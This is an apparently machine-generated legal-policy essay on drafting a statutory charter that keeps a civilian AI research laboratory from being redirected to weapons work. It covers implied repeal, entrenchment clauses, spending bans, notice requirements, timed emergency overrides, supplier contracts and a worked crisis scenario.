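When Congress passes a law that seems to conflict with an older one without saying which should prevail, courts presume that Congress did not mean to repeal the older law. They try to give effect to both, and find an implied repeal only if the two cannot coexist or Congress clearly meant the new law to replace the old one.

In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), for example, employees of the Bureau of Indian Affairs argued that a 1972 law against job discrimination had ended the bureau's hiring preference for Native Americans. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because the preference came from a specific 1934 law, while the 1972 law was general. The presumption is especially strong for spending bills, as the first Tellico ruling showed.

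This presumption would help the Laboratory against the Defense Production Act. A government lawyer would have only a weak argument that extending the Act after the charter passed made the Act the newer law, because changing an expiry date does not suggest that Congress meant to alter anything else.

If the charter's drafters want more protection than a presumption, they could add a clause saying that a later law changes the firewall only if it does so expressly. Several federal statutes have clauses like this. Under the National Emergencies Act, for example, a later law overrides the Act only if it refers to the Act and declares that it "supersedes" it. Posner and Vermeule call this partial entrenchment, because a simple majority can still repeal the law but has to do so openly.

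Courts have not treated these clauses as binding. In *Marcello v. Bonds* (1955), Carlos Marcello challenged his deportation because his hearing officer worked under officials who investigated and prosecuted immigration cases. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 restricted such arrangements and said a later law could change its rules only "expressly". But in 1952 Congress had created a separate procedure for deportation hearings. The Supreme Court held that this was clear enough to exempt the hearings from the 1946 Act, and that Congress did not have to use "magical passwords" to do so.

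Justice Antonin Scalia went further in *Lockhart v. United States* (2005). The government was withholding part of James Lockhart's Social Security benefits to collect old student loans. Under the Social Security Act, a law can make an exception to the Act's protection of benefits only by expressly mentioning that protection. The Court unanimously ruled against Lockhart because Congress had done so in a 1996 law. Scalia agreed with the result but argued in a separate opinion that the mention should not matter. When a later law plainly conflicts with an earlier one, he wrote, the later law governs "regardless of its compliance with any earlier-enacted requirement" of this kind.

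The 2012 sentencing case shows that such a clause can still affect how judges read a later law. Corey Hill sold 53 grams of crack in 2007, when the minimum sentence for that amount was ten years. Congress cut it to five in August 2010, four months before his sentencing. A statute from 1871 keeps old penalties in force for earlier crimes unless the new law "expressly" provides otherwise, and the 2010 law did not. The Court ruled 5–4 that Hill should get the lower minimum anyway. Breyer, writing for the majority, treated the 1871 statute as a "background principle of interpretation", which meant judges had to be sure the new law pointed clearly toward a change. In dissent, Scalia agreed that express-statement requirements are "ineffective", but he did not think the 2010 law was clear enough.

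An express-repeal clause in the charter would therefore do little if a later Congress plainly ordered the Laboratory to build a weapon. It would help more against a vague law, because it would give judges another reason to think that Congress had not meant to override the firewall. It might also prompt congressional lawyers to name the charter in any bill that affected it, which would warn the Laboratory's supporters before the vote.

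### A two-thirds clause against a defense bill

Suppose the charter bars weapons work and requires a two-thirds vote of each house of Congress to change that rule or the clause protecting it. A year later Congress passes a defense bill with this sentence: "The Laboratory shall develop targeting software for the Army." The vote is 52–48 in the Senate and 221–210 in the House, and the president signs the bill.

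The defense bill prevails over the charter. Under the Constitution, a bill becomes law when ordinary majorities in both houses pass it and the president signs it. The charter cannot add a further condition, so its two-thirds clause has no effect, and a court is left with two valid statutes. The court cannot reconcile them, because the Laboratory cannot both develop targeting software and do no weapons work. The newer law therefore governs, even though it never mentions the charter.

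South Carolina's highest court decided a similar dispute in *Pinckney v. Peeler* in 2021. In 2000 the state's legislature had agreed to take the Confederate flag down from its capitol, in a compromise that also protected many historical monuments and required a two-thirds vote to change the law. The court struck down the two-thirds requirement but kept the protections for the monuments, as Sanders explains. A federal court would probably treat the Laboratory's charter the same way. The firewall would stay in force, except for the targeting work, but a simple majority could change it again.

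The charter would prevail under Posner and Vermeule's theory, because the clause protects itself and the defense bill fell short of two-thirds. But no federal court has adopted their theory, and even they do not say that judges should block the bill.

The result could change if the defense bill said only that the Army "may use federal research laboratories to develop targeting software". A judge could read that as covering only laboratories whose charters allow weapons work, which would give effect to both laws. The firewall would then probably survive, and an express-repeal clause would strengthen the Laboratory's case.

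### Making the government pay

Congress cannot promise never to change a law, but the government can promise to pay someone if Congress does. The leading case is *United States v. Winstar* (1996), which came out of the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Hundreds of savings institutions were failing, and the federal fund that insured their deposits could not afford to close them all. Regulators persuaded healthier firms and investors to take over failing institutions whose debts exceeded their assets. In return, regulators let the buyers count that shortfall, relabeled as "goodwill", toward the capital they had to hold.

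In 1989 Congress sharply restricted this accounting treatment. Many of the merged institutions then had too little capital, and regulators seized two of the three that sued. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. Justice David Souter explained in the lead opinion that the regulators had agreed to bear the cost if the law changed, but had not promised to keep it unchanged. The 1989 law therefore stayed in force.

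More than 100 similar lawsuits followed. Early estimates put the total cost at $20 billion or more, but the eventual payments appear to have been only a few billion. In one of the largest cases, a judge awarded the California institution Glendale Federal $909 million in 1999, but the award fell to $381 million after an appeal.

The Laboratory could use the same approach with a hospital that supplied patient records for civilian research. If the contract promised compensation in the event that Congress assigned those records to military work, the hospital could sue for its losses. However, it would have to show that the officials who signed had authority to make that promise. Many federal contracts also let the government cancel at its convenience and pay much less than full damages.

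Having to pay damages might not deter Congress. Glendale's final award was about 1% of what the Pentagon requested for Defense Production Act activities in fiscal year 2027.

### Treaties and constitutional amendments

The United States could also promise other countries in a treaty that the Laboratory would stay civilian. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, and breaking it could damage relations with allies. But American courts give a treaty no higher rank than a statute, and if the two conflict, the later one prevails.

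Chae Chan Ping, a Chinese laborer who had lived in San Francisco for 12 years, lost his right to return because of this rule. He visited China in 1887 with a certificate that allowed him back into the United States. In October 1888, while he was sailing back, Congress cancelled all such certificates, despite treaties with China that protected resident laborers. The Supreme Court upheld the new law in 1889, holding that "the last expression of the sovereign will must control".

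Congress has overridden even a treaty with its own supermajority clause. In 1867, the government promised the Kiowa and Comanche that it would take no more of their shared reservation without the consent of three-quarters of the adult men. Congress later opened the land to settlers without valid consent, and the Supreme Court refused to stop it in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903).

If Congress assigned the Laboratory weapons work in breach of a treaty, the other countries could protest, demand compensation or stop cooperating, but an American judge would apply the new statute. The president might also withdraw from the treaty without asking Congress, as George W. Bush did in 2002 with a treaty limiting missile defenses.

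A constitutional amendment would bind every later Congress, but it would need the approval of two-thirds of each house and 38 states. The last time Congress proposed an amendment that the states went on to ratify was in 1971. Congress and the states seem very unlikely to amend the Constitution for one research program.

### Laws that last without binding anyone

Rock Creek Park is still a park more than 130 years after Congress dedicated it, even though the word "perpetually" had no legal force. Doran calls obstacles that slow a later majority without stopping it "soft entrenchment". For example, committees can delay a bill, leaders can refuse to schedule a vote, and members may not want to reopen an old bargain.

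Soft entrenchment can also fail quickly. In 2011 Congress capped much of federal spending for a decade and ordered automatic cuts if spending exceeded the caps. Later Congresses raised the caps in 2013, 2015 and 2018. Almost every member wanted money for something the caps restricted, and few voters would have punished anyone for raising them.

A firewall would last longer if it had supporters who noticed when Congress threatened it. Levinson and Sachs (2015) stress that politicians can entrench policies by political means as well as by formal rules. If hospitals, universities and companies in many congressional districts relied on the Laboratory's models, their complaints might protect the firewall better than a two-thirds clause. But a defense contractor with factories in many districts can lobby the same members of Congress.

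That kind of support takes years to build. Vermeule's review of William Eskridge and John Ferejohn's book *A Republic of Statutes* discusses their idea that a few "superstatutes" come to work almost like parts of the Constitution. A law gains that standing only as later Congresses and officials confirm and extend it. The Laboratory would have little of this protection if a defense bill arrived a year after its founding, when it might not yet have released a useful model.

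If the president supported the firewall, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to repeal it over his veto. But a president who wanted weapons work would sign a defense bill that repealed it, and if the next Congress voted to restore the firewall, he could veto that bill.

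## Drafting a charter to withstand emergency powers

If a president and Congress agree to put the program to military work, no clause can stop them. But a well-drafted charter can stop a president from doing so without Congress, or at least force the president to do it publicly. Most of the available clauses have been tried in other statutes.

All of these safeguards depend on a clear description of the forbidden work, because the Laboratory's head could fit almost anything under "civilian purposes". Section 3 of the charter could instead forbid staff to build or adapt models for weapons, targeting or attacks on computer networks, and forbid anyone to give the armed forces or intelligence agencies a copy of the weights. It could also let a named civilian office test models for dangerous abilities, provided the office deletes its copy afterwards. To be this precise, Congress would have to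 argue at length about borderline work, such as software that protects military hospitals.

### Naming the statutes that do not apply

> No order under the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, section 18 of the Selective Service Act or section 706 of the Communications Act may directly or indirectly require work that section 3 forbids, or take computing capacity that a supplier has contracted to the Laboratory.

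With a clause that exempts it from existing emergency laws, the program can rebut the argument that an older emergency law overrides its charter. The Berman amendment is a similar exemption. Courts relied on it to block the TikTok ban in 2020, largely because Congress had barred the president from regulating informational materials even "indirectly".

Lists go out of date, however. Congress has already renumbered the industrial mobilization law, for example. A court might also infer that any statute missing from the list still applies. Each listed statute falls under a congressional committee, and any of those committees could hold up the charter. A bill to reform the National Emergencies Act, H.R. 10132, went to three House committees in 2026, according to the Congressional Record.

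Congress should probably not exempt the Laboratory from export controls or the Restricted Data rules, because a stolen model or a bomb design is dangerous no matter who produced it. The charter could instead require the contractor to send Congress a copy of any is-informed letter within two days.

### An exclusivity clause

> This Act is the only authority for directing the Laboratory's research or moving its model weights, and only a later law that names section 3 can add another.

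An exclusivity clause covers statutes the drafters forgot and vague laws Congress passes later. The best-known example is in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). In 1978 Congress made FISA and the criminal wiretap laws the "exclusive means" for surveillance inside the country, but the section on penalties made an exception for surveillance "authorized by statute". In January 2006 the Justice Department defended President Bush's secret surveillance program by arguing that the 2001 authorization of force was such a statute.

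Congress closed the gap with section 102 of the *FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (2008). The U.S. Code's *Statement of exclusive means by which electronic surveillance and interception* (2019) now accepts only "an express statutory authorization". No court appears to have applied the new wording to a president who ignored it. The main dispute since then was over whether a section of FISA itself allowed the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In 2015, a federal appeals court held that it did not.

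Government lawyers would probably treat the Laboratory's charter the same way. If it allowed "cybersecurity research", they would start with that phrase. The clause would still help in court, because it would put an override in Jackson's weakest category of presidential power. Its main drawback is inflexibility, since Congress would have to name section 3 even in a minor law that nobody opposed.

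### A ban on spending

> No money from any source, including gifts and payments from other agencies, may pay for work that section 3 forbids or for the time of anyone who does it.

The words "from any source" are meant to prevent a repeat of the Iran-Contra affair. The words about staff time matter for model weights because copying a file costs almost nothing. The government owes its employees for every hour they work, however, so paying one to copy the weights would break the ban.

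The Antideficiency Act, a group of laws that began in 1870, adds penalties for officials who spend or commit money that Congress has not made available. Violators can lose their jobs, and a willful violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The agency must report any violation to the president, Congress and the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

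Whether the Act applies can depend on where Congress puts the ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Shutdowns* (2026) describes a long disagreement between the Justice Department and GAO on this point. In a 2007 opinion about refreshments at Environmental Protection Agency conferences, the department concluded that a ban triggers the Act only if it is in the law that provides the money. GAO thinks a ban in any statute is enough. The White House budget office tells agencies to follow the department, so violating a ban that appeared only in the charter might carry no criminal penalty.

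Congress could repeat the ban in each year's spending law, but opponents would get a chance to drop it every year. The charter itself could also provide several years of funding, with the ban attached. That would satisfy both readings and keep the Laboratory open during a government shutdown. However, the committees that write spending bills would lose their yearly control over the program, which they rarely accept willingly.

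Spending bans have a mixed record. In 2011 Congress barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China. The science office still took part in two meetings with Chinese officials that May. The Justice Department's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of the Office of Science and Technology* (2011) found the ban unconstitutional as applied to some diplomacy, while GAO's *Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2011) found that the office had violated the Antideficiency Act. NASA has largely avoided joint projects with China since the ban. The Laboratory is much more like NASA than the science office, and its weapons ban would not interfere with diplomacy.

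The penalties are a weaker deterrent than they look. Kogan (2025), in *How Trump Violated the Law to Pay the Military*, notes that the government has never prosecuted anyone under the Act. He argues that Trump broke it in October 2025, when the Pentagon used leftover research money to pay troops during a shutdown. The White House argued that troop pay had a logical relationship to weapons research because soldiers who could not meet their household needs could not use the technology well. The Congressional Research Service calls part of the White House's reasoning novel. In Axios' *Trump shutdown workarounds test a 150-year-old law* (2025), Georgetown law professor David Super says everyone understands that nobody will face charges, however blatant the violation.

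Kogan points out that a later administration would have five years to prosecute, unless the president issued pardons first. A mid-career budget officer might take that risk seriously even if a cabinet secretary did not. The ban would therefore work best if the charter required a career official to approve spending on any new project.

### Notice before a transfer

> Nobody may move model weights out of the Laboratory's custody, except to publish them, until 15 days after its head and its contractor have each notified Congress in writing. A transfer without both notices is unauthorized.

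A notice clause is meant to prevent secret transfers. Congress enacted one for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, requiring the Pentagon to give 30 days' notice before sending any of them abroad and barring it from spending money on a transfer that broke the rules. On May 31, 2014, the Pentagon sent five prisoners to Qatar in exchange for an American soldier whom the Taliban had captured, and it dated its written notice to Congress the same day.

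The Pentagon argued that a missing notice did not make the transfer unlawful. It also argued that the notice requirement was unconstitutional in this case because waiting would have interfered with the president's duty to protect American lives. In *Department of Defense* (2014), GAO rejected the first argument and declined to rule on the second. It found that the Pentagon had spent $988,400 illegally, but published that finding almost 12 weeks after the detainees had left.

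Trump broke another notice law when he fired a group of inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse inside agencies. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reports that Judge Ana Reyes found the firings illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors. She reasoned that losing 30 days of work was not irreparable harm, which courts normally require before issuing an injunction.

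The last sentence of the sample clause is meant to defeat the Pentagon's first argument from 2014. The two-notice requirement would also prevent a loyal head from complying alone. But the Laboratory would have to wait 15 days even to share an unpublished model with a hospital. Congress could exempt civilian partners, but the Pentagon might then get the weights from one of them.

### An override that expires

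> During an attack on the United States, the President may order the Laboratory in writing to perform a specified defensive task on its own computers. The President must notify Congress within 48 hours. The order ends after 30 days unless Congress extends it by joint resolution, and the President may not repeat the order on the same facts.

This clause gives the president a lawful way to use the Laboratory in a crisis. Unlike most wartime transfer clauses, it ends the president's order unless Congress acts, and it gives the military the model's answers but not its weights. If the Pentagon had a copy of the weights, it could keep using the model after the order ended.

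The nearest existing example is the D.C. Code's *Emergency control of police*, which lets a president use Washington's city police for federal purposes. The president must give Congress his reasons within 48 hours to keep using them after that, and needs a joint resolution to go beyond 30 days. Trump used this power on August 11, 2025, citing a "crime emergency".

The legal limits on Trump's control of the D.C. police held. *Trump’s control of the D.C. police is due to expire tonight* (Treisman, 2025) describes how the administration tried to install its own "emergency police commissioner", but the city sued and the plan collapsed almost at once. Trump suggested that declaring a national emergency would let him avoid the 30-day limit, but experts told PolitiFact that the law has no such exception. A bill from Representative Andy Ogles would have let him extend his control in 30-day steps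 just by notifying Congress (Congress.wiki, 2025). The bill went to a committee, and the takeover ended on September 10.

But Trump had less reason to fight by then, because the mayor had ordered the city to keep cooperating with federal agents, and the National Guard troops and immigration officers could stay in Washington with no deadline. Likewise, if an order to the Laboratory expired, a president could turn to the cloud company instead, unless the charter also covered suppliers.

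Extending the DC police takeover would have taken 60 votes in the Senate, according to Bloomberg Government's *GOP Lets Trump’s DC Takeover End as They Target New Crime Bills* (2025). The charter's drafters would have to decide whether to keep that requirement, which would make extensions harder for a president whose party controls Congress but would also let 41 senators end a useful defensive project during a war.

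### Bills to make every emergency expire

Congress could apply the same idea to the National Emergencies Act. Representatives Chip Roy and Steve Cohen introduced the latest version of the ARTICLE ONE Act, H.R. 10132, on August 20, 2026, according to *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act Requiring Congressional Approval* (Office of Congressman Steve Cohen, 2026).

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), a declared emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it by joint resolution. Congress would also have to approve each power the president used, so it could accept the emergency but reject one of the powers. If Congress did not approve a new emergency in time, the president could not declare another over the same circumstances for the rest of his term. The bill would limit debate in the Senate, so a simple majority could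 approve an emergency. If an attack physically prevented Congress from meeting, the 30 days would start when it next convened.

The bill leaves a large gap for the Laboratory. It would keep the current rules for emergencies that rely only on IEEPA. Most existing emergencies do, apparently including the one over malicious cyber activity. The bill also would not affect powers that need no declaration, such as rated orders, unless Congress also passed H.R. 7688.

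Two rival House bills are also in committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Limiting Emergency Powers Act of 2025* (2025) has a similar 30-day limit. Congress Docket's *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025) summarizes the other, which would require congressional approval and end every emergency after five years. In the last Congress, a Senate committee amended a similar bill, the REPUBLIC Act, which the Niskanen Center supported. All three current bills will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, and the charter should not rely on any of them.

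### A right to sue

> The contractor, any worker told to do forbidden work, and anyone whose data the Laboratory holds may sue the United States, which waives its immunity. The court shall hold a hearing within 10 days and shall stop any violation it finds.

This clause covers cases where nobody has standing or the courts act too late. Congress cannot give standing to parties who have suffered no injury, so the drafters should name parties who would be injured if the charter were overridden. A hospital that had supplied patient records for civilian research would be a good choice.

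The waiver of immunity is essential, because people can sue the federal government for damages only if Congress has clearly consented. FISA lets victims of illegal surveillance sue for damages, and a trial judge awarded them to two lawyers for an Islamic charity whose calls the government had probably intercepted. On appeal, Judge McKeown (2012) held in *Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, Inc. v. Obama* that this part of FISA did not waive the government's immunity. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court dismissed all the claims, so the lawyers received no damages.

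The final words of the sample clause are there because of the ruling on the inspectors general. If the charter required judges to stop any violation they found, a plaintiff might not have to prove irreparable harm. The Supreme Court held in the first Tellico Dam case that the Endangered Species Act required judges to halt construction.

The same right would let people with weak claims harass the Laboratory. A company that wanted to slow a public competitor could find a data supplier willing to sue over almost any security project, and the 10-day hearings would take up the scientists' time. A hearing deadline also does not guarantee a quick end, because an appeals court could suspend the order, as one did after the ruling on the troops in Los Angeles.

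### Contracts that bind suppliers

> The supplier will tell the Laboratory within one day about any government order that affects its service, use other customers' capacity before the Laboratory's to fill that order, and give nobody else access to the Laboratory's weights.

The charter could require these terms in every supply contract. Congress already controls federal suppliers in this way. Section 889 of the 2019 defense policy act bars agencies from doing business with companies that use certain Chinese telecommunications equipment. Huawei challenged it and lost in 2020. The law has changed what contractors buy, although tracing the equipment was expensive and the Pentagon needed a temporary waiver.

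A contract cannot override a rated order, but it can influence which customers lose chips. Suppose the Pentagon orders 50,000 of the cloud company's 100,000 chips. Under the sample terms, the company would first have to use the 40,000 it rents to other customers, so the Laboratory would lose only 10,000 of its 60,000. If the company took more from the Laboratory, the Laboratory could argue that the Defense Production Act did not protect the company from damages, because obeying the order had not required the extra cuts.

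If the charter's list of inapplicable statutes were also in force, the Pentagon could not take even the 10,000. Suppliers would charge more for such terms, and some with large defense contracts would refuse to bid. The company also could not report a classified order. The contract might also promise *Winstar*-style damages, but money would not replace the lost training time.

### Choices outside the text

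Publishing results early would give the Laboratory some protection that does not depend on a judge, because a later secrecy order or export ban would accomplish much less. But publishing a model gives it to every military in the world, including the Pentagon, and nobody can recall a dangerous one. The Laboratory could therefore publish methods and smaller models early and keep the weights of its most capable models private.

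The Laboratory could also keep military staff and classified projects off its site. That would deny the Pentagon a trained team ready to take over, like its nuclear technicians at Sandia Base, and give officials fewer reasons to demand security clearances. But the Laboratory would lose some expert help against foreign spies, and its staff would be slower to help in a real attack.

Spreading the computing across several suppliers would make rated orders less harmful. If the Laboratory rented 20,000 chips from each of three companies with 100,000 chips apiece, any one of them could fill the Pentagon's order for 50,000 without taking any of the Laboratory's chips. But chips training one model have to exchange data constantly, so training across distant sites is slower. More sites also give thieves more places to steal the weights from.

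A cheaper precaution is to encrypt the stored weights and split the key between the Laboratory's head and the contractor, so that neither could copy them alone. This would not help if both gave in to pressure, and it could lock the scientists out if either could not be reached.

### One crisis under two charters

Suppose hackers working for a foreign government shut down hospitals and part of the electric grid. The president wants to use the Laboratory's newest model to find the software flaw they exploited. He also wants to give the Pentagon a copy of the model's weights, obtain 50,000 of the cloud company's chips, and keep foreign researchers away from the model. One version of the charter requires only that the Laboratory work for "civilian purposes", while the other has all the sample clauses.

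| Day | What the government does | "Civilian purposes" only | Strengthened charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orders the Laboratory to find the flaw and hand over the weights | The head decides that protecting hospitals is a civilian purpose and gives the Pentagon a copy that evening. Few people know. | The search starts the same day under a written override. The head refuses to hand over the weights. |
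| 3 | Nothing new | No notice is due. | Congress has the president's notice and can question officials. |
| 5 | Places a rated order for 50,000 chips | The company takes all of them from the Laboratory, and training stops. | The company warns the Laboratory and takes 40,000 chips from other customers. The Laboratory keeps its 60,000, so the Pentagon gets 10,000 fewer than it ordered. |
| 10 | Sends the contractor an is-informed letter | Foreign researchers lose access. The letter stays unpublished. | Foreign researchers lose access, but Congress has the letter by day 12. |
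| 20 | Asks for a version that can attack foreign networks | The Pentagon adapts its own copy, with help from borrowed staff. | A budget officer refuses to approve the work. The head insists, and the contractor sues. |
| 30 | Says the threat continues | No deadline applies. | The override ends unless Congress has extended it. A judge holds a hearing on the attack version. |
| 45 | Denies doing anything illegal | A newspaper reveals the copy. The first lawsuit begins with a fight over standing. | The judge has barred the attack version, and the government has appealed. |
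| 60 | Declares the crisis over | The Pentagon keeps the model, and the Laboratory has lost eight weeks of training. | The Pentagon has the model's answers but no copy. Foreign researchers are still waiting for a license. |

Under both charters, the hospitals get help on the first day. The strengthened charter also stops the transfer and the loss of chips, and it delays the attack version long enough for a judge to rule. Its only effect on the export letter is to make it known to Congress, because the drafters left export controls in force.

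These results assume that the head obeys the law and the contractor is willing to sue. Suppose instead that a loyal head orders the copy on day 1, and a contractor worried about its defense business supplies its half of the key. The transfer is now illegal, and any worker told to make the copy can sue. If one does, a judge might order the Pentagon to delete the weights within a few weeks. The Pentagon could report that it had deleted them, and nobody outside could check. If both keyholders are frightened or willing, the strengthened charter offers a good chance that the transfer will be exposed, but little other protection.

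### Would a rigid firewall invite evasion?

Critics of strict limits argue that a president facing a real attack will override a research program's charter rather than let hospitals fail. If the law gives him no option, they say, he will find a lawyer who can explain the law away, and officials will learn that they can ignore the firewall. The 2014 prisoner exchange supports this argument. The Pentagon believed that giving 30 days' notice could get a soldier killed, so it broke the rule, and nobody went to court over it.

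Supporters of a narrow, timed override reply that it meets the president's legitimate needs, because he can use the model at once for a specific defensive task and explain himself to Congress two days later. The Guantánamo law had no exception for urgent cases.

This is a good answer to the worry about leaving the country defenseless. Most of the urgent work in a cyberattack is finding and fixing flaws, and the Laboratory could do that without giving up its weights. If the attack lasted longer than 30 days, Congress would very likely extend the order, given how quickly it authorized force after September 11. The answer is weaker for a war in which the military needed the model on a ship or a base with no reliable connection to the Laboratory. Because of the firewall, the president would then have to ask Congress for a new law, which would cause some delay.

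The reply does less to prevent evasion. FISA already let officials begin urgent surveillance and seek a warrant afterwards, but the Bush administration bypassed it because it wanted a broader program than the Act allowed. An override can also encourage weak claims of emergency. Trump took over Washington's police while crime there was falling, and the law let him decide whether an emergency existed. The sample clause requires an attack, which is harder to invent than a crime wave, but minor cyberattacks happen every day and a president could cite one.

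The charter should include an override that gives the president the program's help for 30 days but withholds the model weights. A president who wants only that help would have little reason to break the law, and one who broke it anyway could not tell a judge that Congress had left him no choice. But a president who wants the weights would have as much reason to evade the firewall as he would without the override.
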